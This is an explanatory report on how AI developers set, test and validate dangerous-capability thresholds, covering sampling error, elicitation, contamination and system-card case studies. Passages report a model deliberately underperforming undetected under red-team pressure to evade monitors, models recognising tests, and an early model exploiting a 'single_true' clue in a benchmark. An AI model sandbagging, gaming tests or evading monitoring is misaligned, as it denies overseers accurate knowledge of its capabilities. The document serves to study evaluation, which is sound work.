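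Anterola and colleagues set their lowest boundary without using this calculation. They propose extra safeguards for any model that can complete AISI's 32-step attack at all within 100 million tokens, because no model had done so before 2026. They say this boundary would stand even if the dollar figures changed. They also require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky success can't decide the matter. This rule doesn't prevent that, because with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to propose a number.

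### Starting from the capability

These difficulties are a good argument for making capability thresholds primary. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, take this view. They wrote the paper at Pattern Labs, the firm now called Irregular, and they set three conditions for a good capability threshold:

1. It should be reasonably convenient to measure.
2. It should correspond closely to the threat, with a reason to think that a model at this level makes the threat more likely.
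3. Experts who look at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it.

Gekker and colleagues consider the third condition crucial. They would rather have experts argue while designing a threshold than when a company is waiting to release a model. In their example, the threat is software developers who might attack the power plant or similar facility where they work. A model could be over the threshold if it can write malicious code that spreads through the facility's internal network and is highly likely to evade standard security software.

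This threshold fits the threat well, because code that ordinary security software catches would probably do little damage. It doesn't yet meet the third condition, since experts could disagree about what counts as a high probability or as standard software. The evaluator could fix this by naming the products and requiring, say, 8 undetected attempts out of 10.

But a threshold can be easy to agree on and still be in the wrong place. Everyone can agree on whether a model solved 60 of 100 tasks, even if those tasks have nothing to do with danger. The second condition is meant to prevent this. Meeting it requires at least a rough risk model that explains why the capability makes harm more likely, but not an estimate of how much more likely. A threshold that meets all three conditions could therefore allow either $5 million or $5 billion of extra harm a year.

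The two sides are closer than they first appear. Gekker and colleagues accept that a capability threshold can be based on a risk threshold, and cite Koessler and colleagues in support. Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to set the boundaries and should only inform the choice, alongside expert judgement and other considerations. The remaining disagreement is about how much work to put into estimating harm before choosing a capability threshold.

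### When estimates differ by a factor of ten

The highest estimate of the cost of cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues considered is ten times the lowest. If the extra harm from a public release scales with that cost, it would be between about $13 billion and $130 billion a year. Both figures are far above $1 billion, so if the paper's other assumptions are right, the choice of estimate doesn't affect the decision on public release. It could affect the decision on releasing to vetted users only, where Anterola and colleagues say the answer depends on the numbers they chose.

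The disagreement becomes a problem when the limit lies between the estimates. Suppose the estimates of a model's extra harm run from $20 million to $200 million a year, and the limit is $50 million. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests comparing the limit with the average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval, and collecting more data if the interval includes the limit. Using the upper end is safer, but it would restrict the model even if its true harm was only $20 million. Koessler and colleagues suggest a milder response, in which exceeding the limit triggers further tests or a notice to the company's board or regulator.

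Relying on risk estimates also gives companies a reason to produce low ones, and a tenfold range leaves them plenty of room to do so. Koessler and colleagues point out that a regulator could require companies to use outside assessors and to have different people estimate different steps of an attack. That would make it harder for any one estimator to skew the overall estimate.

With a capability threshold, the same disagreement doesn't delay the release decision, because experts who differ tenfold about the harm can still agree that a model took over a test network. But their disagreement also affects which test network is the right one, and a reader who sees only the threshold can't tell that they disagreed. A common response is to leave a safety margin. For example, the recommendations on intolerable risk suggest setting the threshold for open-weight models halfway to human expert level.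 This caution is sensible, but levels have no fixed distance between them, so "halfway" means little until someone chooses a scale.

It seems best to argue about harm first and then test models against a fixed capability. Before a model is ready, analysts would publish the range of boundaries that follows from reasonable estimates, and the company or regulator would choose one towards the cautious end. Even poor numerical estimates help, because they show which step the experts disagree about, a benefit that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also emphasizes. Later evidence could also count against a numerical claim much more clearly than against a claim that a model "significantly" increases risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives an example of a numerical claim: if a model scores above a certain point on a benchmark, we can be 90% confident that expected annual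 damage will exceed $1 billion.

Any boundary chosen this way will need regular review. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, calls clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk "inherently difficult" to establish. Defenders keep fixing old flaws while new ones appear, and they can use the same AI abilities as attackers.

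### Who decides what is acceptable

Even perfect estimates of harm wouldn't show that $50 million a year is tolerable. Existing safety limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances set the unacceptable likelihood at 1 in 10,000 per year. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set it at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

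According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have usually copied limits from other industries or countries. Some have looked at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving, and a few have weighed costs against benefits. None of these methods transfers easily to AI. People choose to drive, but Jackson and colleagues note that the risk of AI-enabled hacking is largely involuntary. Shipping regulators have used company revenue to estimate benefits. For AI, that measure would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery made with it.

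A limit can also sound more acceptable as a percentage than as a dollar amount. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* discusses whether a threshold should apply when AI increases cybercrime by 10%. Ten percent of $500 billion is $50 billion a year, a thousand times the increase that the government tolerated in the worked example.

AI companies have a weak claim to set the limit alone, because they profit from releasing a model while other people bear most of the damage. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. The recommendations on intolerable risk also oppose leaving the decision to industry, and cite a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds. However, governments know less than companies about the models, though they know more about likely attackers. A national government also answers only to its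 own citizens, but a model released in one country can help criminals attack people anywhere, including in places less able to absorb the damage.

In a reasonable division of the work, governments would consult the public and then decide how much harm is tolerable. Independent specialists would estimate the capability level at which a model would exceed that limit, and companies would give outside testers enough access to check whether a model has reached it. If one company does all three jobs, it can move the boundary by adjusting the part that is hardest for outsiders to check, currently the link between test scores and attacks.

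## Deciding whether a model has reached a level

After a company sets a boundary, an evaluator has to decide which side of it a new model is on. The evidence often isn't good enough for a yes or no, so the evaluator needs three possible verdicts: the model has reached the level, it has not, or the evidence cannot rule out that it has.

### Three verdicts

Whoever says a model has reached a level has to prove that it has the capability, and the best proof is a record of the model doing what the level describes. A verdict of "not reached" needs proof too. The developer usually has to provide it by showing that skilled testers tried hard to bring the capability out and failed. If nobody has proved either claim, the right verdict is "cannot be ruled out."

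"Not reached" is a stronger claim than "testers found no evidence of the capability", though the two are easy to confuse. The second is true of every untested model, for which the right verdict is "cannot be ruled out".

A company also has to decide, preferably in advance, what it will do if testing leaves it unclear whether a model has reached a level. A criminal court acquits a defendant if the prosecution hasn't proved guilt, and a company that follows this rule would release the model without extra safeguards. With the same test results, it would add safeguards if it instead followed the rule of a drug regulator, which keeps a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe.

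### Sampling error

Suppose the boundary is a 50% success rate on a certain kind of hacking task, and a model solves 11 of 20. Its score is 55%, but it might have scored higher or lower on a different 20 tasks. The evaluator really wants to know the model's true rate, which is the share it would solve of all tasks of this kind. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

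( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

where *p̂* is the score, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 11 out of 20, the interval runs from about 34% to 74%, so the model could be well below the boundary or well above it. If the model solved 110 of 200 tasks, the interval would be 48% to 62%, which still includes 50%. A score of 55% excludes a true rate of 50% only if the test has nearly 400 tasks.

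A small test also lets weak models pass by luck. The next table gives the chance that a model solves at least half of the tasks, for several true rates:

| True rate | Chance of passing with 20 tasks | Chance of passing with 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24% | 0.2% |
| 45% | 41% | 9% |
| 50% | 59% | 53% |
| 55% | 75% | 93% |

A model with a true rate of 45% is below the boundary, but it passes the short test 41% of the time and the long one 9% of the time. The short test also fails a quarter of the models whose true rate is 55%. Adding tasks helps little when the true rate is almost exactly at the boundary, but a wrong label also matters least there, because such a model is barely different from one just on the other side.

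A cautious evaluator could say "reached" only if the whole interval is above the boundary, and "not reached" only if all of it is below. For a 50% boundary, this rule gives:

| Verdict | Tasks solved out of 20 | Tasks solved out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Not reached | 0–5 | 0–86 |
| Cannot be ruled out | 6–14 | 87–113 |
| Reached | 15–20 | 114–200 |

With 20 tasks, most of the possible scores near the middle lead to no firm verdict, because so few tasks provide little evidence.

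Repeating the same tasks gives an evaluator less information than adding new ones. If a model attempts each of 20 tasks five times, the evaluator has 100 results, but a model that solves a task once will often solve it again. If *n* tasks are attempted *m* times each, the results give about as much information as *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) tasks attempted once each. Here *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same task, which is 0 if the attempts are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With 20 tasks and five attempts at each, the formula gives about 33 tasks for a correlation of 0.5 and 20 for a correlation of 1.

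OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a real test of about this size. Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, and all but one involve previously unknown flaws. Astra solved 10 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1. The Wilson intervals, roughly 27% to 65% for Astra and 1% to 22% for Sol, don't overlap, so even this small test is good evidence that Astra is better than Sol. But Astra's interval includes 50%, so the test can't show which side of a 50% boundary Astra is on.

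Sampling error also affects one of the card's "not reached" verdicts. Astra scored 78.05% on a test of finding 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which matches finding 32 of them. OpenAI reports that this was below its indicative threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement, but the text of the card doesn't give the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for 32 out of 41 is about 63% to 88%, so if the threshold were 85%, for example, this test alone couldn't rule out that Astra's true rate was above it.

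### Errors that more tasks don't cure

Suppose a model solves 45% of 2,000 tasks but would have solved 60% with better tools. The 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 47%, which excludes 60%. Testing the model on more tasks with the same tools would narrow the interval but would not correct the underestimate.

The problem in this example is weak elicitation. Evaluators can underestimate a model by giving it poor tools, too little time or, as with AISI's shorter hacking tasks, a low token limit. Safety training can also hide ability, because a model gets no credit for a question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models have to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Astra scored 48%, or 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Both scores were above the indicative threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but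 the adjustment would have changed the result if the threshold had been 55%.

For its tests of Critical capability in biology, OpenAI also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it hasn't trained to refuse. This version doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test involving coronaviruses, the ordinary version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. Reporting the higher score, as OpenAI did on the protein test, seems sensible when the aim is to measure the most a model can do.

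Contamination is the opposite problem. A model that has seen test questions or their answers in training can score higher without being better at new tasks. OpenAI found signs of this on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but then recalled a different past flaw and exploited that instead. Fresh questions are the best remedy, although they have to be replaced as newer models train on them.

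A test can also contain clues to its answers. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Some early versions of the model worked this out from a setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI found the problem by reading records of what the models did. It also found that the automatic grader in SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, couldn't reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it had another AI agent check the grading.

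Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. OpenAI measures how often Astra reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This counts only what the model writes down, so the true frequency could be higher. If a model recognises a test and does worse on purpose, which is called sandbagging, its score will be too low. Recognising the test doesn't by itself make the score wrong.

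When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. The absence of alarms in its ordinary capability tests is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't underperform there, though this result doesn't show that it did. On the test of five proteins, Astra scored 0%, although the less capable Sol had scored 7.6%. Refusals are an unlikely explanation, because the helpful-only version also scored 0%. The score alone doesn't show whether the cause was chance, poor elicitation, deliberate underperformance or something else.

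Weak elicitation and sandbagging make a model look less capable than it is, so they mainly cast doubt on a verdict of "not reached", whereas contamination and faulty tests can make it look more capable and mainly cast doubt on "reached". An evaluator can defend a success by checking that the attack worked and that the model didn't recall it from training data. A failure is harder to interpret, because a tool or prompt that nobody tried might have worked. This is a good reason to require more than a low score before concluding "not reached".

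### When to act

A company often has to act before it has a firm verdict. It can do so by comparing the costs of its two possible mistakes. A false alarm means adding safeguards to a model that hasn't reached the level, and a miss means failing to add them to one that has. Let *p* be the probability that the model has reached the level, *C*<sub>1</sub> the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>2</sub> the cost of a miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>1</sub>, and the expected cost of not acting is *pC*<sub>2</sub>. Acting is better when

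*pC*<sub>2</sub> > (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>1</sub>, or *p* > *C*<sub>1</sub> / (*C*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub>).

If failing to notice that a model has reached a level is as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability that the model has reached the level is above 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when that probability is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

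Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent half of the $400 million of damage that a model at the level would do on average without them. A false alarm then costs $10 million. A miss costs $190 million, which is the $200 million of preventable damage minus the $10 million saved on safeguards. That is 19 times as much, so the company should act once the probability that the model has reached the level is 5%. The case for acting early is weaker when safeguards are less effective. If they would prevent only 5% of the damage, or $20 million, both mistakes would cost $10 million and the company should wait until the probability is 50%.

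A false alarm can harm a model's would-be users as well as cost the developer money. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the limits on Astra also prevent some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own weaknesses. If criminals already have similar tools, withholding a model from defenders could be a serious mistake.

The rule also needs a probability, which a confidence interval doesn't provide. The evaluator has to combine the test results with a view about what was likely beforehand. Suppose that before the test, every true rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. With 20 tasks and a 50% boundary, the standard calculation, Bayes' rule, gives:

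| Tasks solved | Probability that the true rate is above 50% |
|---|---|
| 6 | 4% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 11 | 67% |
| 14 | 96% |
| 15 | 99% |

A company that acts at a 5% probability that the model has reached the level would add safeguards once the model solved 7 tasks, while one that considered both mistakes equally bad would wait until it solved 11. These probabilities allow for sampling error but not for weak elicitation or contamination, so a real evaluator would have to use judgement to adjust them. They also depend on the starting assumption. If earlier versions of the model had scored just below the boundary, for instance, 7 successes should worry the company more.

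The earlier table gave "cannot be ruled out" for any score from 6 to 14, which covers probabilities from 4% to 96%. One objection to acting at 5% is therefore that it can make a label uninformative. Suppose a company tests 100 models, each with a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, and labels them all "Critical". Adding safeguards to all of them may be right, but only about ten have the capability, so a reader who takes the label literally will be wrong about the other ninety or so.

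The company can avoid this by reporting the verdict separately from the action, for example as "Critical safeguards applied; capability not ruled out; estimated probability 10%". OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it mentions the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity, in February 2026. This wording records what the company did without claiming that the model had the capability.

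Naming the verdict answers most of the objection. Some readers will still drop the qualification, as they may have done when GPT-4o's text was rated "marginally" Medium. A company that has already added safeguards may also see little reason to pay for better tests, so its models could stay at "cannot be ruled out" indefinitely. The company could address this by setting a date for a firmer verdict.

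### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without finding that the model had reached the capability threshold that required them. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, which it has since rewritten, that threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

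Anthropic's *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes the biological tests. They included questioning by experts, virology problems, trials of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and tests of whether it could get around the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the level of help that called for ASL-3.

If Anthropic had required proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, the same evidence would have let it release the model under its weaker ASL-2 safeguards. Applying ASL-3 safeguards instead was reasonable because a company can relax safeguards later if better tests show they were unnecessary, but it can't undo an attack or recover a stolen model. The drawback is that the public learned little from this decision about what Opus 4 could do, and a reader could easily have mistaken "ASL-3" for a finding about the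 model.

### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinions. On September 1, it announced that Astra had reached the level.

OpenAI had begun much of its practical response before the second verdict in September, which mainly changed what the company claimed to know. In August it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for risky actions, and strengthened the model's protection against theft. It also planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. Some earlier controls dated from the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

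A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches the level if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal.

#### ExploitBench

OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for Sol. The test has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets the source code, a short description of each flaw and the change that fixed it. It has five attempts at each flaw and earns partial credit for progress, but one complete success earns full credit.

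This result is weak evidence about either condition. The model didn't have to discover the flaws, V8 is only one component of a browser, and there was evidence of contamination. Astra also got full marks at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so the benchmark was too easy to show the limits of Astra's ability.

#### The newer set of 20 flaws

OpenAI built a similar test to reduce contamination, using 20 high-severity flaws in V8 that became public between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data. OpenAI reports that Astra achieved full control over what the program runs at a rate of 39.0%, compared with 5.5% for Sol.

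Contamination probably doesn't explain all of Astra's fall from 100% to 39%. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and counts the best of several attempts. The newer flaws may be harder. Sol's score fell steeply too. If we treat the 20 flaws as 20 tasks, the interval around 39% is roughly 21% to 60%.

The newer set is better evidence than ExploitBench because Astra is much less likely to have memorised the answers, though the set still starts from known flaws in one program. The most relevant result is that Astra also found and used two unknown flaws, which the test didn't require. This shows that it could discover flaws as well as exploit them, which the first condition requires.

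#### The expert-led tests

The expert-led tests came closest to the first condition. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in each. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

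Astra broke into the browser and got past its sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, and asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded against the official release after another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

These results are hard to explain by memory or luck because the flaws were new and the experts confirmed that the attacks worked. The results also show that the amount of effort can change the outcome. Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts saw one with a large team of agents and more than a day of work.

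#### What still called for judgement

OpenAI didn't specify which condition Astra met, but its summary follows the first. Several words in that condition have no fixed meaning:

- *Many.* OpenAI's experts tested two targets. Irregular adds successes against a database, a mobile phone and other software, though not all of these were hardened or critical. Whether this amounts to "many" depends on the reader.
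- *All severity levels.* The newer set contained only high-severity flaws. It is plausible that a model able to exploit the most serious flaws can exploit lesser ones, but Astra's uneven results on Irregular's challenges are a reason not to take this for granted.
- *Hardened.* Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges. With so few, the interval for its true success rate runs from 0 to about 35%, so this result doesn't rule out some ability at that level.
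- *Without human intervention.* The experts gave no technical help, but they noticed that the first browser lacked protections and asked Astra to try again. A strict reader could count that as intervention, although feedback of this kind is much less than a skilled attacker would contribute.

OpenAI's public summary is also looser than the condition. It describes Astra as able to exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The summary leaves out "all severity levels" and replaces "without human intervention" with a phrase that would allow occasional guidance.

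There is less evidence for the second condition. Astra solved 9 of Irregular's 10 long attack scenarios at least once, but a model can complete a long attack without inventing a new strategy. AISI's later result on the Zero Energy network is more relevant because nobody had planted a way into the network, but it was also a simulation.

The first condition was probably met if a handful of important systems counts as "many", but someone who wanted a broader sample could reasonably have stayed at "cannot be ruled out". This disagreement matters little for the choice of safeguards, because even a small probability of such a capability would have justified them. It matters more for public understanding. Axios reported that OpenAI had found Astra to be a "critical" cybersecurity risk, but OpenAI's finding was about capability, and the company judged the risk acceptable with safeguards in place.

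### Early-warning alerts

A company can also act before the point where it can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. Google DeepMind has done this with early-warning alerts, which are set below the threshold. A model that sets off an alert hasn't necessarily reached the threshold, but the company should look at it more closely and start preparing.

The margin between the alert and the threshold should depend on how fast models improve and how accurate the test is. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60, models gain up to 10 points between rounds of testing, and the measurement error is up to 7 points. An alert at 43 should then go off before any model crosses the threshold. This works only if progress is fairly steady. Between Sol and Astra, success on Irregular's Easy challenges rose by 49 percentage points, which is more than most margins would have covered.

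An early example was Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in the spring of 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Google tested it against two cybersecurity thresholds. Cyber Autonomy Level 1 covered attacks by the model itself, and Cyber Uplift Level 1 covered the help it could give human attackers. Gemini reached neither threshold, but it set off the alert for uplift.

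The uplift test used eight challenges covering four skills: gathering information about a target, developing tools, using tools and avoiding detection. Each challenge is worth 12.5 percentage points, so an alert set slightly below the threshold could differ from it by only one solved challenge. This is a good reason to respond to an alert with more tests rather than a new label.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind expected most response plans to centre on security measures, which make the model harder to steal, and deployment measures, such as safety training and filters, which make it harder to misuse. An alert therefore leads to some of the same work as "cannot be ruled out", but it does not mean the same thing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's official verdict was still "not reached".

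In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the same position. It had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the Critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies. An alert is less informative when successive models all set it off, because it doesn't show how much closer each one is to the Critical level. Google could fix this by publishing the scores or adding more alerts between the first one and the Critical level.

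Google DeepMind's newer Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than its Critical ones, have a similar purpose. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses Tracked and Critical levels separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of human control over AI. For cybersecurity, it assesses only the Critical level. It finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though some parts are becoming automated while people remain involved. This finding is more useful than a bare "not reached" because it shows where the capability is growing.

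The report also examines whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in the weapons assessment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now has a Tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", a model's ability to understand its circumstances and avoid notice. A model that reached this level would need closer scrutiny in every other domain, because its low scores would be weaker evidence that it lacked a capability.

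## How a level can be validated

Validating a level requires checking all the reasoning that leads from the test to the decision about releasing the model. A company can be wrong to release a model that an evaluator correctly placed below a boundary, for example because the test tasks were unlike real attacks or because attackers run the model with better tools.

### Valid for a purpose

Specialists in educational testing define validity as the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a result, not as a property of the test itself. The same level can therefore be valid for one purpose but not for another.

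AISI's shorter hacking tasks give every model the same low token limit, so a level based on them would be valid for tracking progress. It would be a poor basis for approving a release, because an attacker can pay for more tokens. Approval would require assuming that the model couldn't do much more with a larger token budget, and the test provides no evidence about that.

If experts pick two important programs and ask a model to break into them, a success is strong evidence for restricting that model. But it gives little information about how fast models are improving unless earlier models are tested on the same two programs.

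### Kane's chain of reasoning

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, developed a method for checking such reasoning and described it in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The evaluator first writes down each step from a candidate's performance to the final decision, with the assumptions behind it. The evaluator then looks for evidence on each assumption, concentrating on the most doubtful ones. More ambitious claims make more assumptions and so need more evidence. Strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence for another.

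Suppose a model solves 22 of 100 hacking tasks and the boundary for "Capable" is 40. The developer argues: "This model is Limited in cyber, so we can release it." Adapted to AI, Kane's method splits that sentence into four steps:

| Step | What the developer assumes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance to score | 22 is a fair count of what the model achieved | A faulty grader, or refusals that count as failures |
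| Score to wider ability | The model would also do badly at other hacking tasks and with better tools | A narrow set of tasks, or weak elicitation |
| Ability to real-world effect | Attackers would gain little from the model | Users who supply the skill it lacks, or who run many copies together |
| Effect to decision | Release is better than limited access or delay | Slight help to a huge number of attackers, or weights that nobody can recall |

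A developer who is 90% sure of each step in a four-step argument, assuming the earlier steps hold, should be about 66% sure of the whole argument (0.9<sup>4</sup>).

### From performance to score

If people or AI models grade the attempts, two of them should grade the same sample independently. The share of attempts on which they agree can be misleading when successes are rare, as they are for a Limited model. Suppose each grader passes 10 of 100 attempts. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 82, nearly all of them failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

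κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 90 of 100 attempts and would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each grader passed 10 attempts, but they passed only five of the same ones, so they seriously disagree about what counts as a success despite agreeing on 90% of attempts.

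Independent evaluators should also get similar scores. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that Sol scored 55.5% on virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk. SecureBio's own tests gave Sol 53.5% on its Virology Capabilities Test. The questions appear to be the same, and if they are, a gap of only two points rules out many grading mistakes. But both evaluators could still be using questions that have little to do with making a weapon.

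OpenAI ran each challenge in CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, three times, because repeat runs separate reliable ability from luck. But it used only 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble adapting the test to its own systems. A model that solved 17 of the 34 would score 50%, but its score on all 40 could be from 43% to 58%. An evaluator who leaves tasks out should report that range.

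### From score to wider ability

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that its name suggests. Many AI benchmarks offer little evidence of this. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. Many of the benchmarks were presented as measures of broad abilities, such as reasoning, without clearly defining them. Only about 16% used statistical tests when comparing models.

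Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues analyzed the demands of 20 benchmarks in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) and found two common faults. Some benchmarks require abilities they aren't supposed to measure. For instance, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also demands considerable skill in several other areas. Other benchmarks, including some on reasoning about time, cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can't separate a fairly good model from a very good one.

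A model could be wrongly labeled "Limited" for at least two reasons. It might fail hacking tasks because it loses track of long documents, but succeed when an attacker gives it one page at a time. Or nearly all the tasks might be so hard that a model useful to ordinary criminals scores close to zero.

One way to check a test is to compare it with others that are supposed to measure the same thing. OpenAI gave Sol three tests of troubleshooting laboratory work and set each threshold at or near the score of an expert at the 80th percentile:

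| Test | Sol's score | Threshold | Experts who set the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.5% | 31% | 36 |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 48.0% | 36.4% | 12 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (published procedures) | 43.5% | 54% | 19 |

Sol scores well above the threshold on two tests and well below it on the third, ProtocolQA. This is surprising because ProtocolQA uses published procedures, which Sol is more likely to have seen in training. The small group of experts may partly explain the result, since the 80th percentile of 12 people is roughly the third-best person's score. A company that had run only ProtocolQA would have reached a different conclusion about the same ability.

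Developers sometimes extend a result to models they haven't tested in the same way. OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for Sol after long attempts to attack well-defended software, then applied that conclusion to the smaller models Terra and Luna because they did worse on simpler hacking tests. That is reasonable, but smaller models aren't always less capable. On a biology test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Terra scored highest of the three after OpenAI adjusted for refusals.

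The best evidence for this step is a correct prediction about tasks that the model hasn't attempted. Suppose "Limited" implies a success rate of at most 10% on a certain kind of task. Other evaluators write 200 new tasks of that kind, keep them secret and test the model on them. About 20 successes would fit the label, but with 45 the label would be wrong, because a model with a true rate of 10% would almost never succeed that often.

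### ADeLe: levels that predict

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is the fullest attempt so far to build levels that make such predictions. Zhou and colleagues rate tasks by what they demand, and models by what they can do, on the same 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | Attention and search; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing the limits of one's knowledge; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
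| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the task is; how long it would take a competent person |

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". A written guide describes every level and gives three example tasks for it. In one puzzle, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

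Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which produced 289,944 ratings. To check these, five people rated a sample and then agreed on shared ratings. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs closely, averaging 0.86 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This is evidence that people and GPT-4o understand the levels in the same way, but the predictions are needed to judge whether the levels capture what makes a question hard for a model.

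To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions at each level and drop those that demand more on any other scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve that falls as demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts it would succeed half the time. For knowledge of natural sciences, 3,785 questions remained, and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in the study, had an ability of 4.3.

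A model's ability depends much less on the mix of easy and hard questions than its average score does. Llama answered 62% of those questions correctly. If an evaluator added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. A developer therefore couldn't lower its model's level just by adding hard questions, as it could lower an average. Results from other models don't affect the ability either.

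Comparing a task's demands with a model's abilities also explains failures. If a task demands level 4 logical reasoning and the model's ability is at level 2, the model will probably fail, even if its other abilities are strong.

For the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 language models. It receives a question's 18 ratings, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. The averages below give more weight to the more capable models:

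| Questions to predict | Ranking score | Typical error in the stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

The ranking score is the chance that the program rated a randomly chosen question the model got right as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It did as well as the program on familiar tasks (0.84) but worse on tasks left out of training (0.79), and its predicted probabilities were much less accurate.

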